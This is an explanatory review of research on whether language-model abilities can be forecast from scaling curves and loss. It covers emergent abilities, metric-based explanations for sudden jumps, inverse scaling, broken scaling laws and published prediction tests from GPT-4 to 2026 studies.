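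Steinhardt lists four emergent shifts in AI. Cheap storage made machine learning practical by about 1995, and cheap computation did the same for deep neural networks by about 2015. Few-shot learning appeared in 2020. The fourth, from 2021, is grokking, in which small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. After 1,000 steps of training, the networks answered every training question correctly and almost no new ones. Their scores on new questions began to rise after about 100,000 steps and were nearly perfect by 1 million.

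He concludes that pure extrapolation undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. Four cases he chose himself are thin evidence for this, and he admits that his list probably reflects selection bias and favors recent events. How sudden a shift looks also depends on the scale of the graph. Grokking looks abrupt on the usual logarithmic axis, but the climb could have taken up to 900,000 of the million steps.

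A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* pointed out that all of Steinhardt's evidence came from experiments and none of it showed that philosophers predicted the shifts any better. The reader wrote that Steinhardt had shown, at most, that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt replied that he had not meant to call philosophy superior. He thought machine learning researchers typically relied on data for 95% of a prediction, and he would prefer closer to 50%, though he put himself at 70%. He had not given up on forecasting either, and had commissioned a contest to predict benchmark scores the year before.

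### What unpredictability can justify

If developers can't infer a model's abilities from its loss, they can't use loss to show that the next model will be safe. This supports frequent testing before release. GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% with a 13-fold increase in size, so a developer who tested only after every hundredfold increase could miss the whole change.

The same premise rules out a forecast that a particular danger will arrive at a particular scale. Someone who predicts that models will be able to run cyberattacks on their own at 10²⁷ operations is claiming to know how ability depends on scale, which is unknown if the premise is right. The ability might appear sooner, much later, or never from scale alone. Past surprises in arithmetic and translation do not help much, since they show that some abilities arrive unexpectedly but not that dangerous ones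 will. Defenders of the position also risk making it impossible to refute if they count every jump as support and dismiss every smooth trend as the wrong thing to measure. Christiano's demand for bets was a fair response to that risk.

Defenders can reply that policy needs only a plausible range for the chance of danger. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would let a developer prevent $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The test is worth running if the chance of danger is above 0.01%, so a developer who thinks it is between 0.1% and 5% should run it without seeking a more precise estimate. This is a strong reply for cheap precautions, which include most of what Ganguli and colleagues proposed.

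The argument is weaker for expensive precautions. Delaying the same model at a cost of $1 billion would make sense only if the chance of danger were above 10%, which is higher than the entire range of 0.1% to 5%. The range also has to come from evidence other than the loss curve, such as tests of what existing models can do and how quickly that is changing. Without such tests, one person can call a 1% chance plausible and another 50%, and they will disagree about whether to delay.

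## Why single abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly

Forecasters, academic critics and alignment researchers mostly agree that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Their first disagreement is over whether abilities improve smoothly too. Finnveden assumed in a benchmark forecast that most would, while Ganguli and colleagues described abrupt jumps but did not count them systematically.

### How often abilities appear suddenly

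A few months after Ganguli's paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The score stays near random guessing until training compute reaches a certain amount, then climbs well above chance.

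| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

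These thresholds are less exact than they look because, as with Gopher's MMLU score, the gaps in size between the tested models are wide.

Many of the cases came from BIG-bench, and two members of the team sorted its 210 tasks by hand. Scores jumped from chance on 67 tasks and improved smoothly on 58, while no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 fit none of these patterns, mostly because scores did not depend on model size, though on five of them larger models did worse. Jumps therefore occurred in about a third of the tasks, which fits Ganguli and colleagues' impression that such tasks are a minority but not especially rare. The type of task was a poor guide to whether scores would jump. Arithmetic had relatively few jumps, while analogies and social reasoning had many.

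Flat performance on a task up to today's largest model is weak evidence that scale will never help. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context benchmark, OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance on the benchmark with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

Forecasters cannot treat the model size at which an ability appears as fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

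### Falling loss with no gain in accuracy

Wei and colleagues also checked whether models had been improving before their scores rose. They measured the loss on the answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped. In models trained with up to about 10²² operations, accuracy was close to chance, but the loss on all six tasks was already falling.

The team could not use the falling loss on the right answers to predict where the jump would come, although it looks like the early warning a forecaster wants. On the three multiple-choice tasks it was also partly misleading, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowered the loss on the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

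A model's loss can fall without its accuracy improving. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 99%. It is right half the time, and its average loss is 2.3 nats. A second model gives each option 50%. It is also right half the time, but its loss is 0.69 nats. The second model is less overconfident but no better at telling the options apart. In LaMDA, the probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a larger scale, and accuracy rose at that point.

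### The argument that scoring creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute both that abilities appear suddenly and that their arrival is unpredictable. They argue that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A metric that gives credit only for perfect answers can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, while a continuous metric applied to the same outputs shows a smooth curve.

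Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Loss per digit (nats) | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.05 | 77% |

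Longer answers make the jump sharper. For a 20-digit answer, raising accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% would raise the chance of getting every digit right from about one in a million to 1% to 36%. Small tests add to the effect. A model with 20% accuracy per digit would get a five-digit answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions, which would hide any progress up to that point.

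The same pattern appears in real models. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and his colleagues found that the share of digits models predicted correctly in addition problems rose gradually as the models grew.

Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the right option first, and then it gets full credit. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, a problem that Schaeffer and others took up in 2024. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even if progress on each group is smoother. It recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, question group and prompt are changed before calling it emergent.

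### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Many users need the whole answer to be right, and for them a rise from 3% to 77% is a real change in what the model can do. Four correct digits out of five are no use to someone doing accounts, and an attacker's program may not run if one line is wrong. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but the article went too far in suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

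On this argument, a developer can predict such a jump by measuring small models' chance of getting each digit right, extending that trend, and calculating when whole answers will become reliable. OpenAI used a similar approach to predict GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems. But the developer has to know in advance which task matters and what counts as a right answer.

Scoring may not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already tried several partial-credit metrics on three tasks where models write out an answer, and the jumps appeared under all of them. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, since a partial-credit metric can still respond unevenly to steady improvement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the later literature that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in task scores but do not eliminate it.

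Another way to test the argument is to look for jumps in measures that have no threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range in a model's output, change abruptly at the same point. This is evidence that a network can reorganise suddenly, but the models were small, and a change in vocabulary is much less than a new ability. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also describes structured computations that form spontaneously inside models, such as internal representations of arithmetic, though spontaneous formation can be gradual.

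Random variation between training runs could also produce apparent jumps. One run might learn a task that another does not, even if both use the same design and data and differ only in their starting random numbers.

Suppose each training run either learns a task and scores 90% or fails and scores 10%. If the chance of learning it rises from 10% to 30% to 60% over three model sizes, the average score rises steadily, from 18% to 34% to 58%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see either a jump from 10% to 90% or no improvement, and where the jump comes will depend on luck. In this example the odds change smoothly, so both sides would be partly right. Nobody can afford to train the largest models dozens of times, though, so a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next one will have the ability.

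### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, performance gets worse as loss falls, which is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that covered five orders of magnitude in compute (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a first or second prize.

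The team suggests four causes:

- **Memorised text overrides the prompt.** When a prompt asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, larger models are more likely to correct it.
- **Models imitate faults in human writing.** One winning task tests a basic rule of logic: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false.
- **An easier task distracts from the real one.** In one case, the contestants inserted "not" into ordinary questions, so a model that answered the original question got the new one wrong.
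- **Correct examples in the prompt mislead.** One prompt shows several bets in which good odds always led to a win, then asks about a bet with good odds that happened to lose.

The tasks are not hard for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not apply here either, because the contest scored the winning tasks by the loss on the right answer, a continuous measure.

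Many of the trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. The team tentatively suggests that small models can do neither the distracting task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can ignore the distraction.

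A U-shaped curve does not mean that a model has solved the task. On several of the six tasks with such curves, the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest. On the other four, where performance had declined steadily with scale, including one worked example in the prompt ended the decline, so part of the problem was that the models had misinterpreted the prompt. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. In one contest task, models must ignore any instructions in the text that follows the prompt's own instruction, and they first got better at this with scale and then got worse.

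Inverse scaling also turns up in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models from four families did worse than smaller ones. These make up 4% to 11% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The paper reports a very large average effect, but this is exaggerated because the average covers only problems selected for showing the effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they use more compute to reason before answering.

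The reversals matter more for forecasting than the failures do. A forecaster who had extended the contest's curves to a model with only five times the compute would have predicted the wrong direction for more than half of the tasks.

### Why a sharp bend gives no warning

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that can describe jumps and reversals as well as steady trends. It joins several power laws end to end, and it is the curve that a reader recommended to Finnveden in place of his sigmoids. With one bend, it is

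y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is whatever is growing, such as compute or data. The constant a is the lowest error possible, b sets the starting height, c₀ is the slope before the bend, and c₁ is how much the slope changes. The bend comes at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper.

With enough bends, an equation like this can fit almost any curve, so a good fit to past data proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on points they had left out of the fit. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 75% of the language tasks in their comparison, while the next best equation did so on 10%.

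The last factor in the equation shows why some bends can't be detected in advance. Suppose c₁ = 1, ignore a, and consider the error at half the scale of the bend. If the bend is gradual, with f = 1, the factor is 0.67, so the error is already a third below the old trend and the change is detectable in a fit. If the bend is sharp, with f = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, a difference of 0.01% that ordinary variation between training runs would hide. Yet at twice the scale of this sharp bend, the error is half what the old trend predicted.

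Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, with more than a thousand runs for each amount of training data. The curve bent sharply at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of it only if the fit included runs with at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had done infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to 415. If the curve has a second sharp bend further out, no existing method can predict what happens after it.

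Developers of large models have far less data than this. For some of GPT-3's tasks, the seven smaller versions were enough to predict the score of the largest, but for many others the results varied too much from run to run. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of fitting a single best curve and instead treats the extrapolation as uncertain. This reflects the uncertainty better, but if the data contain no trace of a bend, the estimated chance of one depends on the method's initial assumptions.

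### What a forecaster can still predict

An ability can depend on loss and still be impossible to forecast from it. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models trained on the same data had the same abilities when their loss was equal. This held across different sizes and designs, even for abilities that were hard to predict. If so, a developer can tell what a new model can do by testing an older one with equal loss. That does not help with a model whose loss is lower than any before it, which is the case forecasters of dangerous capability care about.

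The evidence weakens the claim that jumps are always unpredictable. Researchers have a reasonable chance of predicting when scores will rise if they know which task to track, can measure partial success on it, and have smaller models that already partly succeed. Some of the jumps counted in BIG-bench may therefore reflect poor measurement rather than real surprise. The evidence doesn't help predict an ability that nobody has thought to test, and it can't rule out a sharp bend in the score curve just beyond the largest model.

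The same point on a smooth curve can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, because how reliable a model has to be before an ability matters depends on how it is used. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, which would make the model useless for any legitimate job that has to work the first time. But if failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

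## How well loss has predicted task scores, tested since 2023

Finnveden could check his benchmark forecast against only three later models, and he had to estimate the loss of each. Since 2023, researchers have tested the second step, from loss to task scores, more directly by fitting a curve to weaker models and checking its predictions against the scores of stronger ones.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

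OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions made before GPT-4 finished training, one of which was its final loss. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to their results. GPT-4's measured loss, on company code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction. This supports using compute to predict loss over four orders of magnitude, at least for a developer who controls every detail of the training.

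The other prediction was for part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants.

The logarithm makes very rare successes informative. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a model with ten times the compute solves it once in 100. An ordinary score would barely change, but the negative logarithm falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, three more increases bring it to about 1.4, or a pass rate of 26%.

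OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore can't predict when a model will start to solve problems that smaller models never solve, which is the kind of surprise that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

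Averaging the logarithms of pass rates also gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves, which is how an ordinary score is calculated. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary score is about 50%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. A method that predicts one of these numbers well may therefore predict the other poorly.

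Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, compute or training data. It published an advance prediction for only one benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether it tried others. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example was the inverse-scaling task about bets that had good odds but lost. Among smaller models, performance on this task fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

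### An average error of six points

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied a method close to Finnveden's to many more models, with 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-curve relating loss to benchmark scores. To test the method, it fitted the curve without the strongest models and compared the predictions with those models' actual scores.

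Predictions of total scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points when made one order of magnitude ahead, and by more when made further ahead. Six points is small compared with the full range of scores, but it is nearly as large as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU. A forecaster could use such a curve to predict roughly how good the next generation of models will be, but not to choose between two similar models.

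Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them, but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs models that have already made some progress, because a steep rise is hard to predict from models near the bottom of the curve. Epoch AI still saw the results as support for a scaling-focused view of AI development.

These were back-tests on models whose scores already existed, so the researchers could choose a curve type that fit the data. The loss figures were also estimated, not measured. Like Finnveden's checks, the back-tests show that model size and training data together predict average scores fairly well, but they do not test how well measured loss alone predicts them.

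### Predicting agent scores from simpler benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did not use loss. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on eight common benchmarks and looked for a few underlying quantities that would explain most of the differences. One quantity, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family of models (versions of different sizes from one developer), general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

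Ruan and colleagues then predicted scores on two benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks over many rounds of action. They fitted the relation on weaker models and held out the strongest, including GPT-4. On AgentBench, the typical error for GPT-4 and Claude 2 was about 1.5 percentage points. On AgentBoard, where GPT-4 was the only held-out model, the error was about 6 points. Programming ability contributed most to the predictions on both.

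They also applied the method to four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. The table compares the typical errors, in percentage points, of predictions for held-out models based on training compute and on simpler benchmarks.

| Task | From training compute | From simpler benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
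| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues could often predict where scores would rise sharply from models that scored only slightly better than chance. With so many models, an apparent jump between two sizes turned out to be a steep but smooth curve. To guard against fitting the method to known results, they published their equations in May 2024, before testing them on newer models. The predictions held up well that September on 20 such models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

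This is good evidence that abilities improve together, as Finnveden had hoped when he averaged his benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that loss predicts task scores. To predict the agent score of a model that hasn't been trained yet, a forecaster using this method must first predict its scores on the simpler benchmarks, which requires knowing how efficiently its model family will turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues also warn that models may have seen some benchmark questions in training, which their method does not correct for.

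### Close fits on 18 tasks out of 46

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined individual tasks instead of averages, using another team's published data on 46 tasks. Scaling studies usually assume that the score is a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss. This held for only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to show a clear one, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

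According to Schaeffer and his co-authors, the team that published the data had found a clearer trend after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. The same models can therefore support both the forecaster's reading of scaling and the sceptic's, because their average score follows a usable curve but their scores on most individual tasks do not.

The 39% is the share of tasks that fitted one family of curves, not the share that anyone could predict. Lourie and colleagues count sudden rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but the S-curves that Epoch AI and Ruan used can follow some of these rises once they have begun. A task may also show no trend because it is too hard for the models in the sample. For these reasons, 39% could understate predictability, but it could also overstate it, because a close fit to existing scores does not guarantee a good prediction for a larger model.

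Their results on changes of setup are more troubling for forecasters. Researchers who compare models trained on different text have to measure loss on some common text, and the choice of that text can reverse the conclusion. The team compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their scores were the same.

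Lourie and colleagues also compared two research projects that had tested similar models on ten of the same tasks. On three of the tasks, the trends differed between the projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. One project had used fewer answer options, and the two also differed in model design and question format. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend vanished in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, a problem that a wider range of models would fix.

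Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases, and they limit their conclusion to current practice. Better methods could make prediction more reliable, just as training neural networks became routine after researchers learned how to do it. *Small-Scale Experiments* identifies more thorough tuning of small models as a likely improvement. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could not see a scaling law for loss, but with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Laws for task scores start from those losses, so poor tuning can make them inaccurate too.

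### How wrong answers make accuracy hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to predict from scale. They tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks and traced, for each question, the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

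1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of all the text that could come next.
2. The researcher discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The model gets the mark if the right option has the highest probability.

At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only about 40% did after the researchers restricted the probabilities to the listed options, and converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

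A model's loss on the right answer can improve while its multiple-choice score gets worse, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the three wrong ones 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, with the rest going to text that is not an option. The right answer has half of the probability on the options, more than any other, so the model gets the mark. A larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer fits, and gives the right one 4% and the wrong ones 6%, 1% and 1%. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 4.6 nats to 3.2, but the right answer's share has dropped to a third, behind one of the wrong answers, and the model loses the mark. A law for loss on the right answer does not predict how the probability of the most tempting wrong answer will change with scale.

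This result limits the argument, made in 2023 by some of the same researchers, that better metrics make apparent jumps disappear. A smoother metric can remove a jump without making the score easy to predict. The Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities for the options are from a perfect answer, was only slightly more predictable than accuracy in most cases. It gives partial credit but still depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

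Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also fitting scaling laws to the wrong options, because the probabilities models gave those options varied with compute in ways that might be predictable. Their explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write a program, the right answer isn't compared with a fixed list of wrong ones, which may partly explain why OpenAI's prediction for HumanEval worked. The models they studied had at most 13 billion parameters, and many were only partly trained, so larger models may behave more regularly.

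### Equal loss and different training

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested Finnveden's assumption that models with equal loss get similar scores. GPT-3's results could not test this, but Du, Zeng and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data separately. They found that models with the same loss performed equally well on various tasks, as long as the source of the text, the token vocabulary and the model design stayed the same.

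The same study also found that, on certain tasks, models improved only after their loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models whose loss is above the threshold will not predict performance below it. Ruan and colleagues had more success extrapolating from models that scored slightly above chance, which suggests that scores from the early part of a rise are useful for prediction and scores from the flat stretch before it are not.

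In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of this condition matter. They found that the training data determined how loss on one body of text related to loss on other text and on tasks, while model size, training settings and token vocabulary usually had little effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, changed little.

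In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call this "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and rely on it in their own work. But the relation Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe is between losses, and Schaeffer's results show how poorly the loss on an answer can predict its score.

The relation between loss and task scores does not hold when the training data changes. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same design on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on some tasks, including HellaSwag. Publicly available models with similar loss on the same text also scored differently on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

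Ge and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of loss over all tokens, much as academic critics had argued. They trained a small scoring layer to give more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. With the weighted loss, their predictions on six benchmarks were typically off by a few percentage points, including for models trained on a different mix of data. This supports the critics' diagnosis but also shows that token losses contain more information about ability than their average does. The method learns its weights from the task scores of existing models, so it cannot be used for an ability that no model has shown.

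Even when models are trained on the same data, loss may not be enough to predict their task scores. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports three cases in which models with equal loss performed differently on downstream tasks.

- Models did better if training continued after the loss had stopped falling.
- Models trained by standard algorithms did better than models that the researchers had deliberately trained to transfer badly.
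- Larger models did better than smaller ones.

The last case seems to contradict Du and colleagues. A likely explanation is that the differences appeared mainly when loss was close to its minimum, where very different models have almost the same loss. If so, equal loss is a good guide to equal ability at ordinary losses but a worse one near the minimum. That would be a problem for the Direct Approach, whose target loss is only 0.006 nats above the minimum.

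### The state of prediction in 2026

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted equation with a small neural network that learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop. The network takes as input a model's task scores from the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and it predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-curve from loss to score.

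The comparison favoured the logistic laws in one respect, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true later loss but did not give it to the network. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the task's average score | Logistic law | Network given past scores only | Network given past scores and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
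| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, knowing the exact loss was hardly better than guessing the average. About 90% of the network's advantage came from using past scores and a more flexible method, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding the average probability instead of the token probabilities gave no benefit. Once a forecaster knows a model's past scores, its average loss seems to add very little.

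The logistic laws' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. One would expect this if the relation between loss and scores depends on the training data. The network did better than the logistic laws on unfamiliar families, and it also predicted scores on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training.

Its prediction task was fairly easy in other ways. Going from 20% of a training run to the end is only a fivefold increase in compute, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. The 66 tasks are also less varied than that number suggests, since the paper's ten benchmarks add up to 66 if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts as one. All had a fixed set of answers, so the results may not carry over to writing programs or longer work.

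Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on harder tasks (competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming) and compared the rankings with the models' loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They then measured how well each model predicted worked solutions by stronger models, for example how often the next token was among its top five guesses. A combination of such measures, chosen using other tasks, had a correlation of 0.81 with the task rankings.

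These models had all been through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers use different methods for it, and the aim is no longer to predict ordinary web text, so loss on such text was unlikely to rank the models well. But forecasters face the same problem, because the models people use have also been through post-training.

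In another test, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times later. The average error over ten benchmarks was 5.9 percentage points using loss, 5.5 using compute and 2.4 using their own measures. On HellaSwag, the loss curve fitted the early scores well but missed the final one by 9 points. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the others even where it does worse, which is too generous, since on ARC-Easy it missed by 4.9 points and the loss curve by only 0.1. No method was best on every benchmark, and the test used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

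Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score developers can reach with a given amount of compute after good post-training. Using thousands of models, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with the same pretraining compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the boundary.

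Compute predicted these upper limits more consistently than it predicted the scores of models before post-training, when larger models often did worse than smaller ones from other families. But Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so their result shows that the relation can stay stable for a few months, not that it extends to models larger than any before. In mathematics, the exception, an improvement in training methods raised scores without any increase in pretraining compute, and a forecast based on compute would have missed that gain.

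### Averages, short distances and familiar training

Averages are more predictable than single tasks partly because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. If predictions for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points, and the misses are unrelated, the prediction for the average will miss by only about 3 points. But a new mix of training data can raise or lower many scores together, and averaging does not remove an error that all the tasks share.

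This helps explain why a developer can predict more than an outside forecaster can. OpenAI could train small models in the same way as GPT-4 and track their performance on the same problems as size increased, so a thousandfold extrapolation was manageable. An outsider predicting a model several years ahead must guess what data and methods its developer will use. Most of the other successful tests covered about one order of magnitude or less. Finnveden's forecast extended over five or six orders of magnitude and the Direct Approach over about nine, far more than any published test has covered.

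A loss curve is therefore reasonable evidence that the next model in a family will do better on average, and of roughly how much better. A forecast of a dangerous capability usually concerns one ability, in a model much larger than any that exists, trained by methods nobody has settled on yet. The tests since 2023 give little support for using loss to make such forecasts.

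## How forecasts and sceptical predictions turned out

When researchers test a scaling curve by holding back the strongest models, the scores they predict already exist. A forecast published before the result is known, with a number and a date, is a harder test. Some of the best-documented such forecasts concern mathematics, where sceptics had unusually good reasons to expect slow progress.

### An extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters

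*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer that software can check. The best model tested got 6.9% right. Six university students each attempted 20 of the problems. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

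*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. Two of the paper's results reproduce this figure. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases.

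The trend covered little more than one order of magnitude in model size, so the estimate was bound to be sensitive to the scores used. GPT-3, tested with examples in the prompt, scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. The same calculation with those scores gives about 10²⁹ parameters, a million times fewer but still too many for anyone to build such a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues were not sceptical about scaling in general. They wrote that very large transformers were already solving most other text-based tasks. Their claim that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms, and not just bigger models, was conditional on the trend continuing.

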